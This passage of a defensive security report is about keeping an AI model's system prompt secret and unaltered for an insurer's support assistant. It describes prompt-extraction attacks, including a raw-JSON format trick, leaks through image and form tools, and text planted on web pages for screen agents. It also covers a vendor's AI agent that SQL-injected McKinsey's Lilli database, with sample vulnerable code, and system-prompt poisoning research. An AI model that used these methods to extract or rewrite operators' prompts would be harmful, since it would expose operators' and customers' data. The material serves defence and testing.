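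3. A second model examines the pattern of links in any unusually strong cluster and decides whether it looks like extraction or an ordinary customer rephrasing a question.

AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack questions mixed into ordinary traffic. On the small open model Qwen 2.5, it cut PLeak's rate of exact prompt recovery from 95% to 1%. It added about 33 milliseconds per question and handled about 22 questions a second, while simpler detectors handled 35 to 39. Either speed should be enough for the insurer, where about 28 conversations start each minute.

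False alarms would be a bigger problem for the insurer. On multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of ordinary questions. With 40,000 conversations a day, the insurer would get roughly 540 to 1,370 false alarms even if every customer asked only one question. Nayan and colleagues tested with one attack for every nine ordinary questions. Real attacks on an insurer are surely much rarer, so most of the insurer's alarms would be false. AdvGuard responds to a suspicious cluster by blocking the rest of the session, which is harsh on a customer whose ceiling is leaking. The insurer could pass flagged conversations to a member of staff instead.

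The detector's second and third stages need a cluster of at least 30 questions, so only the first stage can catch an attacker who succeeds sooner. In one test, that stage alone caught only 69% of attacks. Nayan and colleagues used only English questions and excluded attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts and attacks that arrive through documents or tools.

### Leaks that a chat filter misses

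An assistant can keep its system prompt secret and still disclose much of its hidden context. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab found this when it tested a customer's support assistant before launch. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself in some way, and all failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and demanded output in raw JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and attempt 131 produced the first leak.

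The assistant never revealed its system prompt in more than 200 attempts, but it did reveal the names of its specialised agents, its tools and the values it passed to them, the verdicts of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. A filter that looked only for phrases from the system prompt would have let all of this through.

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The filter would check what kind of content is leaving, for instance by rejecting tool results and document metadata in an answer that should be ordinary prose. This is a different job from catching translations, so the conclusion need not conflict with the poor result there. El Yadini demonstrates the leak on a mock health insurer whose server passes the model's output to the customer without this check. The mock-up is simpler than the real system and doesn't show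 how often the attack would succeed elsewhere.

Users can also extract prompt text without it appearing in the chat. In January 2026 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued an advisory about The Librarian, an assistant that manages email, calendars and documents. According to the advisory, *The Librarian does not secure its interface*, a user could get the full system prompt by having the image tool draw it or the document tool add it to an uploaded file. A filter on the chat text would not have caught either. The advisory also covers more serious flaws in a web-fetching tool, which gave access to the internal systems of the company behind The Librarian. The company fixed the flaws and retired the tools, but told CERT/CC that prompt content is "not a secrecy boundary in our threat model".

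That is close to OWASP's position, and it is reasonable if the prompt contains nothing that needs protecting. In *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue*, Mindgard, the security firm that found the flaws, reports that the prompt stated the user's subscription level. Mindgard recommends defining and enforcing such privileges in code.

Restricting the chat to prewritten replies does not prevent extraction either. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an assistant that could answer only with fixed sentences but could also fill in forms for the user. The security firm's testers got it to write its system prompt into an email field, about 100 characters at a time. Among other fixes, Praetorian recommends checking that an email field contains an email address.

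The insurer can apply the same idea to its tools. `check_weather` accepts only a postcode and a date, so it can carry almost no stolen text. `open_claim` takes a free-text description that the customer may see again in a confirmation email, so the insurer has to filter it as carefully as the chat.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to restrict because their tasks require typing. Li and colleagues put attack text on web pages that six such agents viewed, and the agents typed out parts of their instructions in response. The attacks recovered 4% to 77% of the important terms, depending on the agent.

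### A test for the insurer

Unlike most researchers, the insurer knows the real prompt and can check every answer against it. A reasonable test would take a few days.

1. Set up a copy of the assistant with the live model, prompt, tools and defences, but with invented customers. Put a different made-up word in the system prompt, in each tool description and in each group of searchable documents. If one of these words turns up in an answer, the testers know which part of the hidden context leaked.
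2. List the lines that matter, such as the order of questions and the tool names. Decide in advance what a tester would have to learn for each line to count as leaked.
3. Give the testers ordinary customer accounts and at least 200 attempts, since a limit of 100 would have missed the Quarkslab leak. Divide the attempts among direct requests, changes of format or language, automated search and reconstruction from ordinary answers.
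4. Repeat anything promising in ten fresh sessions, because a question that fails twice may work the third time.
5. Collect everything the assistant produces, including the text it passes to tools and any emails or files that follow.
6. Record for each listed line whether the testers got the exact words, the meaning or nothing. Use the automatic scores to sort the answers, and have a person read the doubtful ones.
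7. Run a few thousand real customer questions through the same defences and count the wrong refusals.

The insurer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the tools or the confidentiality wording. A small edit to the tone hardly justifies another 200 attempts, but a short automated version of the test could run after every edit.

A test that extracts nothing is weaker evidence of security than it looks. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone else who made 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough for them to publish the prompt online. Real attempts also aren't independent. Quarkslab's first 129 failures gave almost no indication of how well the next method it tried would work.

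A pass shows that a curious customer is unlikely to get the prompt from that version of the assistant by the methods tested. That may be all the insurer needs if the prompt contains only the assistant's tone, the order of its questions and some public rules. A pass does not show that the prompt is safe from someone who can open the logs or query the database, because the testers used only the assistant.

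If the testers recover the order of questions, the insurer should assume that competitors can too. It is then hardly worth paying extra to hide that line in the database, and the insurer can spend the money on controlling who may change the record.

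## Finding every copy of the prompt and limiting who can read it

The insurer has to find out where its prompt is stored before it can decide who should read it. The prompt is one row in one table, but the application also copies it into the logs every time it calls the model. If a conversation takes five calls, 40,000 conversations a day add 200,000 copies, and thirty days of logs contain six million.

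An easy way to start is to add a nonsense word to the live prompt, let the assistant run for a day, and then search for the word in every system the company owns. It will probably turn up somewhere nobody would have listed, such as an error report or a spreadsheet of sample conversations. A search won't find copies in old backups or on other companies' servers, so the engineers also need to trace where each request goes.

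| Copy | Who can often read it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt record and its earlier versions | Anyone with a general database account, including reporting tools | Let only the application and the prompt's editors read the table |
| Backups | Storage administrators, and anyone who can restore one | Encrypt them, restrict restoring, and set a date for deletion |
| Caches | Server administrators, and other programs that share the cache | Keep the copy in the application's own memory |
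| Browser | Every logged-in user, if the server sends the text | Send it only to the editing page |
| Application logs | Much of the engineering department | Record the version number instead of the text |
| Tracing tool, which records each step of a request | The same people, and the outside company that runs it | Remove the prompt before the record leaves |
| Test systems | Developers and contractors | Use a separate test prompt |
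| Model provider | Some of its staff, and anyone who breaks in | Contract terms, retention settings, and a prompt without secrets |
| Router or reseller | Every company between the application and the model | Choose the provider by name, or buy from it directly |

The logs are a good place to begin, because many people can open them and few need the prompt's text. Each entry can instead record the prompt's version number and the values the application inserted. An investigator can then rebuild the full prompt from the prompt store, if the store keeps old versions. The entry should also include a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if even one letter does, because someone could alter the stored prompt without changing its version number.

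Backups still contain data the insurer has since deleted, including the old weather key. Developers also copy the live database to test systems to get realistic data, which puts the prompt on a machine with a weaker password.

### A model list that included the prompts

The copy in the browser is the easiest to overlook because it can arrive there without appearing on the screen. This happened in Open WebUI, a chat platform that organisations run on their own servers, where administrators can create models for colleagues and attach system prompts to them. When an ordinary user logged in, the application requested the list of available models from its server, and the reply included the administrators' system prompts along with the model names. Any user could read the prompts by opening the browser's developer tools, which display the traffic between a page and its server, without tricking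 the model or sending an unusual request.

The flaw is CVE-2026-45351, and its public record dates from 15 May 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives it a severity of 6.5 out of 10 (medium). The flaw affects every version before 0.8.9, which fixes it. The score reflects an attack that works over the network, needs only an ordinary account, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. The entry also lists manipulation of the model's input and output as a risk, but the score includes no loss of integrity. That seems right, since the flaw let people read prompts but not change them.

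Open WebUI is designed to operate entirely offline, according to *CVE-2026-45351 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A company might well choose it to keep data away from outside providers, but still show its system prompts to every employee with a login.

Open WebUI 0.8.9 still had a related flaw in its sharing settings. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45387* (2026), an administrator who gave a group "read" permission on a model, which allowed its members to use the model, also let them read its system prompt. Version 0.9.5 fixed this flaw. Its severity score was 4.3, which differs from the earlier flaw's score only because the assessors rated the loss of confidentiality as high in one case and low in the other. Both flaws disclose system prompts to ordinary users, so an operator should check what its own prompts contain before deciding how urgently to upgrade.

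The cause of the second flaw is easy to repeat because software with a single "read" permission is likely to grant both the right to use an assistant and the separate right to read its instructions.

### Private prompts with public histories

CVE-2026-22663 is a flaw in prompts.chat, a site and software package for sharing prompts. Users can mark a prompt as private, but the software checked that mark only in some places. According to NVD (2026), this let unauthorised users retrieve a private prompt's current content, version history, change requests and examples. Titles and descriptions also leaked through page metadata, the hidden text that search engines and link previews use. The developers fixed the flaw in commit 7b81836, and earlier versions are vulnerable.

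A leak of the version history can do more harm than a leak of the current text. The insurer's current prompt is nearly harmless, but an earlier version contains the weather key and the £1,500 payout limit. Change requests may also include an editor's explanation of why a rule exists, which is useful to someone trying to get around it.

In both products, the server sent a stored record, or part of one, to people who should have received less. Hiding a field on the page doesn't protect it, because the user's browser has already received it. The server must limit the fields it sends to each role, at every endpoint that can return a prompt.

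For the insurer, the customer's chat window needs the assistant's display name and greeting. A claims manager who edits the support prompt also needs its text and history, but not the records of other assistants. The application needs the prompt text, the model settings and the tool list. An engineer should list the fields each one may receive, rather than the fields to remove, so that a column added later, such as `internal_notes`, stays private until somebody decides to share it.

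Testing this takes an afternoon. The tester logs in under each role, visits every page, saves everything the server returns, and searches the results for the nonsense word. The search should include exports, error messages and page metadata, since the prompts.chat leak was in page metadata. A second search, for a word that appears only in an old version, checks whether the history is exposed.

### What encryption at rest protects

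Encryption at rest means a database or storage service scrambles data before writing it to disk and unscrambles it with a key when an authorised program reads it. This protects the prompt from someone who steals a disk or copies a backup file without the key. Many cloud services do it by default.

Encryption at rest does not protect against a query that arrives through the application. The database decrypts the row for any account with the right to read it, whether the application or an intruder is using that account. Encrypting Open WebUI's disks would not have kept the prompts out of its model list, because the server would have decrypted them before sending them.

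Amazon's Bedrock service, which stores prompts as well as running models, offers some control beyond the default. Operators can encrypt a stored prompt with a key that they manage themselves. Trend Micro's *Encrypt Bedrock Managed Prompts with Customer-Managed Keys* lists the benefits:

- The operator decides which accounts may use the key, so a person needs permission for both the prompt and the key.
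- Disabling the key cuts off access at once, without touching the prompt.
- Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, records each use of the key.

The record is probably the most useful of these for the insurer. If the application normally fetches the prompt once a minute, a decryption by a contractor's account at three in the morning is easy to spot. Disabling the key is less selective, because it also stops the insurer's own assistant from loading its instructions.

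Trend Micro, a security company that sells checks for such settings, rates the use of Amazon's default key as a high and unacceptable risk. That rating is hard to justify for a prompt with nothing secret in it, since the default key already protects the data if a disk is stolen. Trend Micro also warns that Amazon's command for changing the key replaces the whole prompt record and deletes any field the engineer leaves out. An engineer who supplies only the prompt's name and the new key will end up with an empty prompt.

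For more protection, an operator can have the application encrypt the prompt before storing it, with the key kept outside the database. An intruder who reads the table directly then gets only encrypted text. The application must still decrypt the prompt to use it, so the copies in its memory, its logs and its calls to the model provider remain readable.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

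The model provider has to receive the prompt in readable form, so the insurer depends on the security of the provider and any company in between. Few customers can check either. In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos found a way to test both from outside, and Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November.

From July to November, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a web link, a server name, a password or an access key for Amazon's cloud. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged everything. Any person or program that used a key must have got it from the one prompt that contained it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that Dragos could match each attempt to the exact prompt,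 model, router and privacy setting.

That identified the request but not always the company that leaked it, because a request may pass through several companies. A router such as OpenRouter forwards it to a provider, which may forward it again. So Dragos also mapped the routes. It put the address of an image on its own server in its requests, and every system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. It also sent slightly faulty requests, and each router wrapped its own error message around the one it received from the next company. Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred included a system that it could not identify.

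Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest theft, the attackers got all of the couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each in a single request. These included keys from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. The attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials, and tried to create their own users so they could return.

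At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, which asks a provider not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. Moore said a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The setting limits what an honest provider stores, but it doesn't stop an attacker from copying requests as they arrive.

Prompts also leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers offered low prices, logged the requests they received and read them. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into Dragos's test servers. Customers could reach these sellers without knowing it, because another router had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace.

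Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Some of these marked prompts had gone to American companies that resell the laboratory's models. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

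Software can open a link in a prompt without a person reading the prompt. MiniMax, a Chinese model company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties, and it has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. Dragos did not name its laboratory, so it is unclear how much of the finding this explains. Even by MiniMax's account, a security tool kept part of requests that customers had marked for zero retention.

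In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints and notified customers who might be affected. An endpoint here is one provider's access point for one model. The tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three dropped providers are the three that attackers broke into.

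*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares incidents that some providers have since described themselves. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was handling live requests without its full protections, and could read those requests during processing. A routing error at Novita forwarded some requests to MiniMax, which customers had not expected. At Together AI, an automated coding agent published an access token by mistake, and someone used it to download stored prompts. The company had kept these prompts as samples for software testing, and five were planted decoys, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). A provider's logs and test systems therefore belong in the insurer's inventory too, even though the insurer can't search them.

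### What the thefts mean for a system prompt

An attacker who copies whole requests also gets the system prompt in each one. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the three providers were processing real customers' requests alongside Dragos's bait requests, and that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

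The attackers whom Dragos watched wanted credentials. Nothing suggests that they cared about an assistant's instructions, but the method could hardly have revealed it if they did. A competitor who copied the insurer's order of questions would not use a key or open a link. The thefts that Dragos found are therefore a minimum, and an untouched marker does not show that nobody has read the prompt.

The experiment also doesn't measure the risk to any particular operator. Dragos chose which services to test, and most of the problems it reported were at hosting companies, routers and resellers. An insurer that buys directly from its model's developer exposes its prompt to fewer parties, and Dragos considers this the smallest exposure available from an outside service. Some exposure remains, because large American providers also came back to open planted links, one of them more than two months after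 a single request.

The results mainly justify the work the insurer has already done. If the weather key had still been in the prompt, a thief at the provider would have had it within hours. An operator that uses a router should choose the underlying providers by name and check that changing the privacy settings changes where its requests go. It should also ask its developers what they use for experiments, because someone who tries a cheaper model for an afternoon can send the live prompt through a marketplace the company would never have approved.

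### Planting a marker in the insurer's prompt

Dragos recommends that developers plant such secrets in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. The insurer, which has just removed a real key from its prompt, can now add a fake one.

1. It creates an access key for an empty cloud account that has no connection to its other systems. The key permits nothing of value, and any attempt to use it alerts the security team.
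2. It writes the key into the prompt as the login for an old storm archive that the assistant no longer uses. It then runs a few hundred ordinary customer questions to check that the model never mentions the archive.
3. It uses a different key for each copy. The stored row has one. When the application fills in the customer's name, it replaces that key with a second, which goes to the model provider. The tracing tool and the test system get their own.
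4. It changes the provider's key every week and the row's key every month, so that a touched key also gives a rough date for the leak.
5. It keeps the list of keys outside the database, where an intruder who reads the prompt cannot look up which key is false.
6. It tries each key once to make sure the alarm works.

A key makes a better alarm than a link here. Automatic scanners open links, as MiniMax's did, which would cause false alarms that the security team would soon learn to ignore. A program can also test a key automatically, but there is little innocent reason for it to do so.

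The nonsense word can stay in the prompt as a second marker, in case someone who reads the prompt ignores the key. The insurer can search for the word on public websites where collectors post extracted prompts, and scan the assistant's answers for it. Klu (2026), a software vendor, puts the false-alarm rate of such scans near zero because the string never occurs naturally. The scans are more likely to miss a leak, since the word would probably survive translation into French but not Base64 encoding, which a user could ask the assistant to apply to the prompt.

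### When someone uses the key

Suppose the alarm goes off for the key that went to the model provider in the first week of March. The security team should first check the assistant's own answers from that week onwards, because a customer who extracted the prompt through the chat would have got the same key. If the key appears there, the insurer can replace it and carry on, because it had already made the prompt safe to disclose.

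If it does not appear, someone probably copied the text in transit between the application and the model, or from the provider's storage. The same requests contained customers' names, their policies and whatever they had typed about their homes, so the insurer has to treat the alarm as a possible theft of personal data, which is more serious than a leaked prompt. Under UK law, it must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of such a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

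The team should tell the provider immediately, since the three providers in the Dragos experiment did not know, and ask which companies handled the requests. If it cannot get a credible answer, it should move the assistant to another provider. Cornelißen advises treating everything in the affected prompts as disclosed, replacing any keys, tokens and passwords, and checking the accounts behind them for unusual activity. For the insurer, these include credentials that customers or staff typed into the chat. The false key should stay active for now, because it opens an empty account and each further attempt to use it gives the investigators another address and time.

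The application never sends the key in the stored row to the model, so an alarm for that key means someone has read the table, a backup or the editing page. The database's access records, if the insurer keeps them, should help narrow down which, and the age of the key shows which backups could have contained it. The team then has to find out what else the intruder's account could do. Until it knows that the account could only read, the team should assume that the intruder may also have rewritten the prompt, and compare the live text with the last approved version.

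## Testing whether an outsider can reach the prompt table

The insurer should find out before any break-in which parts of its application can reach `prompt_config` and what each can do there. The best-documented case of an outsider reaching stored prompts involves Lilli, an internal assistant that the consultancy McKinsey launched in 2023. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, reported in March 2026 that it had reached Lilli's production database from the open internet without a password, and that the database held Lilli's system prompts.

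### CodeWall's account, 28 February to 9 March

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an AI agent that started with only McKinsey's domain name. On 28 February, the agent found public documentation for the API of Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform. The documentation covered more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where the software accepts a particular kind of request. Of these, 22 did not require a login.

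One of the 22 endpoints stored users' searches in the database. Each search arrived as JSON pairs of field names and values. The application passed the values to the database safely but joined the field names directly into the SQL command. The agent noticed this when the database's error messages included field names it had sent. It then made fifteen blind attempts, using the errors to infer the command and its results, which it could not see. After that, production data began to arrive. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 of model use.

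The agent read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with another flaw that let callers fetch records they had no right to see. CodeWall documented 27 findings that day and emailed McKinsey on 1 March. On 2 March McKinsey's security chief asked for the evidence, and the company closed the unprotected endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked the public documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

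### How a field name becomes part of a command

The insurer could easily have the same flaw. Suppose its customers can search their past chats, and the application saves each search with two fields, `phrase` and `language`. A programmer in a hurry takes the column names from the request:

```
columns = ", ".join(search.keys())
db.execute("INSERT INTO searches (" + columns + ") VALUES (?, ?)", list(search.values()))
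```

The question marks are placeholders that keep the values separate from the command, but the column names have no such protection. If a request contains a field called `banana` instead of `language`, the database returns an error saying that the table has no column called `banana`. The error is harmless, but it shows that the database parsed an outsider's word as part of a command, and an attacker would send SQL in place of that word.

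Veracode's *CWE 89 SQL Injection flaws*, a guide to fixing problems that the company's code scanner reports, includes a very similar example in Java. The programmer had used placeholders for every value, but the scanner still flagged the command.

More placeholders would not help, because databases do not accept them for table names, column names or sort orders. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends that these names come from the program itself. If the request has to choose between them, the program should translate each incoming name into one from a fixed list:

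```
allowed = {"phrase": "phrase", "language": "language"}
columns = ", ".join(allowed[name] for name in search)
```

`banana` is not on the list, so the lookup fails and the command never reaches the database. Since every search has the same two fields, the insurer could also write both column names into the command. OWASP strongly discourages the other common fix, neutralising dangerous characters in the input, because it is fragile and works differently in each database.

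A team's application can have this flaw even if the team's own code doesn't, because many applications use a library to build their SQL commands, and some of those libraries have had the same flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-30951* (2026), in version 6 of Sequelize, a library for Node.js, anyone who controlled the field names in a JSON object could read any table until release 6.37.8 fixed the flaw. Release 5.2.6 of Django, a widely used web framework, fixed a related flaw that let a crafted set of names inject SQL through column aliases. The insurer therefore has to check the versions of its libraries as well as its own code.

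### Why the scanner missed it

CodeWall ran ZAP, a popular free scanner, against Lilli, and ZAP did not find the injection. Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years.

ZAP's default settings probably explain its failure. In *How to Perform all XSS Attacks on POST Body* (2025), Simon Bennetts of the ZAP project told a user that the scanner attacks all the values in a JSON request but not the parameter names. Testing the names too would typically double the scan time and is usually not effective. ZAP has an optional script that tests them, but CodeWall does not say whether it switched the script on, so the result is not evidence that ZAP was incapable of finding the flaw.

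A scanner would also have had difficulty flagging the 22 open endpoints, because it cannot determine which pages a company meant to put behind a login. The *Active Scan* page of ZAP's documentation warns that automated scanning cannot find broken access control and that people should always test by hand too.

### What the database held

CodeWall says that its agent gained "full read and write access to the entire production database". It reports finding 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants, 94,000 workspaces and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. CodeWall also lists 728,000 files, but the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes these as a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never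 at risk".

The agent also found 95 configurations, made up of system prompts and model settings for 12 model types. They revealed Lilli's instructions and guardrails, and which models McKinsey had fine-tuned.

It is not clear how the agent read them. CodeWall lists the 95 among its findings beyond the SQL injection, but then says the injection reached the database that held Lilli's system prompts. Both could be true if an open endpoint also returned the prompts. One security director quoted by The Stack called them "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall said only that an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, without saying how many of the 95 this covered.

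### Whether an outsider could have rewritten the prompts

According to CodeWall, rewriting the prompts would have taken one UPDATE statement, the SQL command that changes existing rows, inside one web request. It doesn't report changing any, which is to its credit, since Lilli was someone else's live system. It also published no payloads (the text its agent sent), so nobody outside can check whether an UPDATE would have worked. Several things would have had to be true:

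- **The account could update the prompt table.** The search function saved searches, so its database account could certainly add rows to one table. It does not follow that the account could change rows in another.
- **The flaw and the driver allowed a suitable command.** The driver is the software that carries commands from the application to the database. The attacker needs it to accept a second command after the original one, or needs to alter the original so that it changes the prompt table. Many drivers run only one command per call unless a developer changes a setting. PostgreSQL refuses a second command when the driver sends the values separately, although some drivers merge the values into the text first.
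- **The database kept the change.** An error often cancels everything in the same call, and the agent was working its way through errors.
- **Lilli loaded the altered row.** A change to a row that the application no longer reads has no effect.

CodeWall's claim of full write access implies at least the first two. CodeWall may have confirmed them with a harmless write, but its account doesn't describe one.

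An attacker who can inject SQL may be able to read data but not change it. Assessors scored the Sequelize flaw 7.5 out of 10, with a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so they treated it as a way to read data. OSV's *CVE-2026-25544* (2026) gives 9.8 to an injection flaw in Payload, a content management system, and rates the loss of integrity as high. In the attack it describes, an outsider first reads password reset tokens from the database, then uses them to take over accounts.

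The insurer could be vulnerable to the same indirect attack. If its database contains reset tokens for the claims managers who edit the prompt, someone who can only read the database could take over a manager's account and change the prompt through the editing page, without running an UPDATE statement.

### How much of the account to believe

McKinsey confirmed that there was a vulnerability. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, says the company fixed the issue within hours and that its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. D'Angelo notes that McKinsey had already told The Register the same on 9 March. The statement does not mention system prompts, employees' own messages or write access, so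 it does not address the CodeWall claim that matters most for a prompt store.

The most thorough independent criticism is Edward Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*. Kiledjian finds the chain of flaws plausible and thinks CodeWall probably found a serious vulnerability, but objects that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took. The totals might be records the agent retrieved, or only row counts. If they are row counts, CodeWall and McKinsey could both be right, since an agent can count 46.5 million messages without reading them.

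Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour claim, because blind injection is usually slow. The speed is easier to believe if the agent mostly counted rows, and the detailed error messages would have helped. Kiledjian thinks CodeWall is too categorical in saying that a changed prompt leaves no log trail, and questions whether McKinsey's disclosure policy covered Lilli. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered the policy explicit permission.

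CodeWall had a product to sell. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* calls the hack a "calling card", and Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee. In a Hacker News thread, a commenter identifying himself as the founder said that a language model had written most of the factual content from the agent's findings. That makes the missing evidence more of a problem, because a model can change "could reach" to "had" without anyone noticing. However, Price says that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before publication. That gave McKinsey a chance to object to serious errors, but it doesn't mean the company confirmed every claim.

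On this evidence, an outsider could almost certainly inject SQL into Lilli's database and probably read its prompts. An outsider could plausibly have rewritten the prompts too, but that is unproven.

CodeWall's later reports on two other consultancies make such powerful database accounts look like a common mistake. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an endpoint that accepted database queries from anyone and ran them through an account with full write privileges. In *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent found a username and password in a file that the website sent to every browser, then found an injection flaw behind the login. The database account behind that flaw could read and write across 11 databases. Any logged-in user could also read Bain's 18,621-character system prompt without injection, because it was in the data attached to conversations.

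These reports come from the same seller and have the same weaknesses as evidence. CodeWall also picked both firms because it expected them to have McKinsey's problems, and it does not say how many other companies its agent tried and failed to enter. So the reports can't be used to estimate how many prompt stores are open in this way.

### A reachability test for the insurer

The insurer can check things about its own system that outsiders cannot check about Lilli. It knows the system's accounts, driver and code, and it can build a copy to experiment on.

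1. **List every route to the shared database.** The engineers start with the application's code and the web server's logs, because documentation tends to omit old routes. They add the prompt editing page, reporting tools, scheduled jobs and test systems. They also search the files that the website sends to browsers for passwords.
2. **Try each route without logging in, then as an ordinary customer.** Any route that answers when it should refuse is a fault, whatever the later steps find.
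3. **Note which database account each route uses.** The connection settings should give the answer. The database's own list of live connections is a useful check, since settings files go out of date.
4. **Build a copy with invented customers.** It needs the same accounts and rights as the live database. An ordinary backup of a single PostgreSQL database leaves out the accounts, which the server stores separately, so the engineers have to copy those too.
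5. **Log in to the copy as each account.** The tester tries to read `prompt_config`, and then to replace the assistant's greeting with a nonsense word. If the database accepts the change, the tester waits a minute for the cache to expire and starts a chat to see whether the assistant uses the new greeting.
6. **Send unexpected field names and sort orders to every route on the copy.** The tester switches on full database logging and searches the log for the made-up names. A name that appears in the command itself, outside the values, reveals a flaw. The log is a better guide than error messages, because an application can hide its errors from users and still have the flaw.
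7. **Send two harmless commands in one call through the application's own driver.** Asking for today's date twice will do. If both run, an injection flaw could probably add a command of its own. If only one runs, the attacker would have to alter the existing command, which is harder but sometimes possible.

In step 5, trying the change is more reliable than reading a list of permissions, because an account can inherit rights from a group or have them as the table's creator. Some accounts also end up with far more power than anyone intended. OWASP describes SQL Server installations where web applications had to run as the database's owner because the other standard roles could not run stored procedures, which are commands saved in the database.

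The insurer's results might look like this:

| Route | Who can reach it | Database account | Can read `prompt_config` | Can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with the assistant | Customers | `app_main` | Yes | Yes |
| Search of past chats | Anyone, because the login check is missing | `app_main` | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt editing page | Claims managers | `app_main` | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly reports | Analysts | `reports` | Yes | No |
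| Branch finder | Anyone | `public_site` | No | No |

The search of past chats needs fixing the same day. If step 6 also finds an injection flaw there, the insurer has most of the weaknesses CodeWall described at McKinsey, and should check the live prompt against the last approved version before doing anything else. An equally bad injection flaw in the branch finder would not put the prompt at direct risk, because the branch finder's account has no rights to the prompt table.

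The chat is a risk even if step 6 finds nothing wrong with it, because its database account can change the prompt. The next flaw in a library like Sequelize would let an outsider change it too. Of the five routes, only the editing page needs to change the prompt, so there is reason to give the others separate database accounts with fewer rights.

The table can go out of date when someone adds a route, opens an internal tool to the internet or changes an account's rights. The insurer can automate step 5 and run it with every release. Steps 2 and 6 take longer, but the engineers need to repeat them only for routes that have changed.

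The `reports` account cannot change `prompt_config`, but it should also be checked for access to password reset tokens or login sessions elsewhere in the database. CodeWall says Bain's activity log contained 36,869 login tokens, each valid for 365 days and stored beside the employee's email address. If the `reports` account can read anything similar for a claims manager, its "No" in the last column should be "Yes".

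## Estimating the harm from an altered prompt

Three of the routes in the insurer's test used a database account that could change `prompt_config`. The potential harm depends on what an intruder could achieve by changing it.

A changed prompt record carries the operator's authority into every conversation that loads it, unlike an ordinary prompt injection. The change remains in effect after the intruder has left, until somebody restores the row. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) found that altered system prompts worked without a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training).

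Other stored text can also affect later tasks, but less reliably than an altered prompt. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested text planted in five systems that store memories for AI agents between tasks. The text influenced later tasks in all five, though unevenly, and in the basic version of the attack it affected the task during which it arrived more than later ones. A memory system has to retrieve an item before the model can act on it, whereas the insurer's application loads the prompt record every time.

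Under Guo and Cai's formal definition, altering a prompt counts as poisoning if it changes the model's answer to at least one message. They write this as *f*(*sᵖ*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*sᵗ*, *x*) for every *x* in a non-empty set of messages *X*, where *f*(*s*, *x*) is the model's answer to *x* under prompt *s*, *sᵗ* is the original prompt, and *sᵖ* is the altered one. This definition includes harmless changes, such as a friendlier greeting, so to estimate harm the insurer also needs to know how many customers send a message in *X* and how the changed answer affects them.

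### Grok on 14 May 2025

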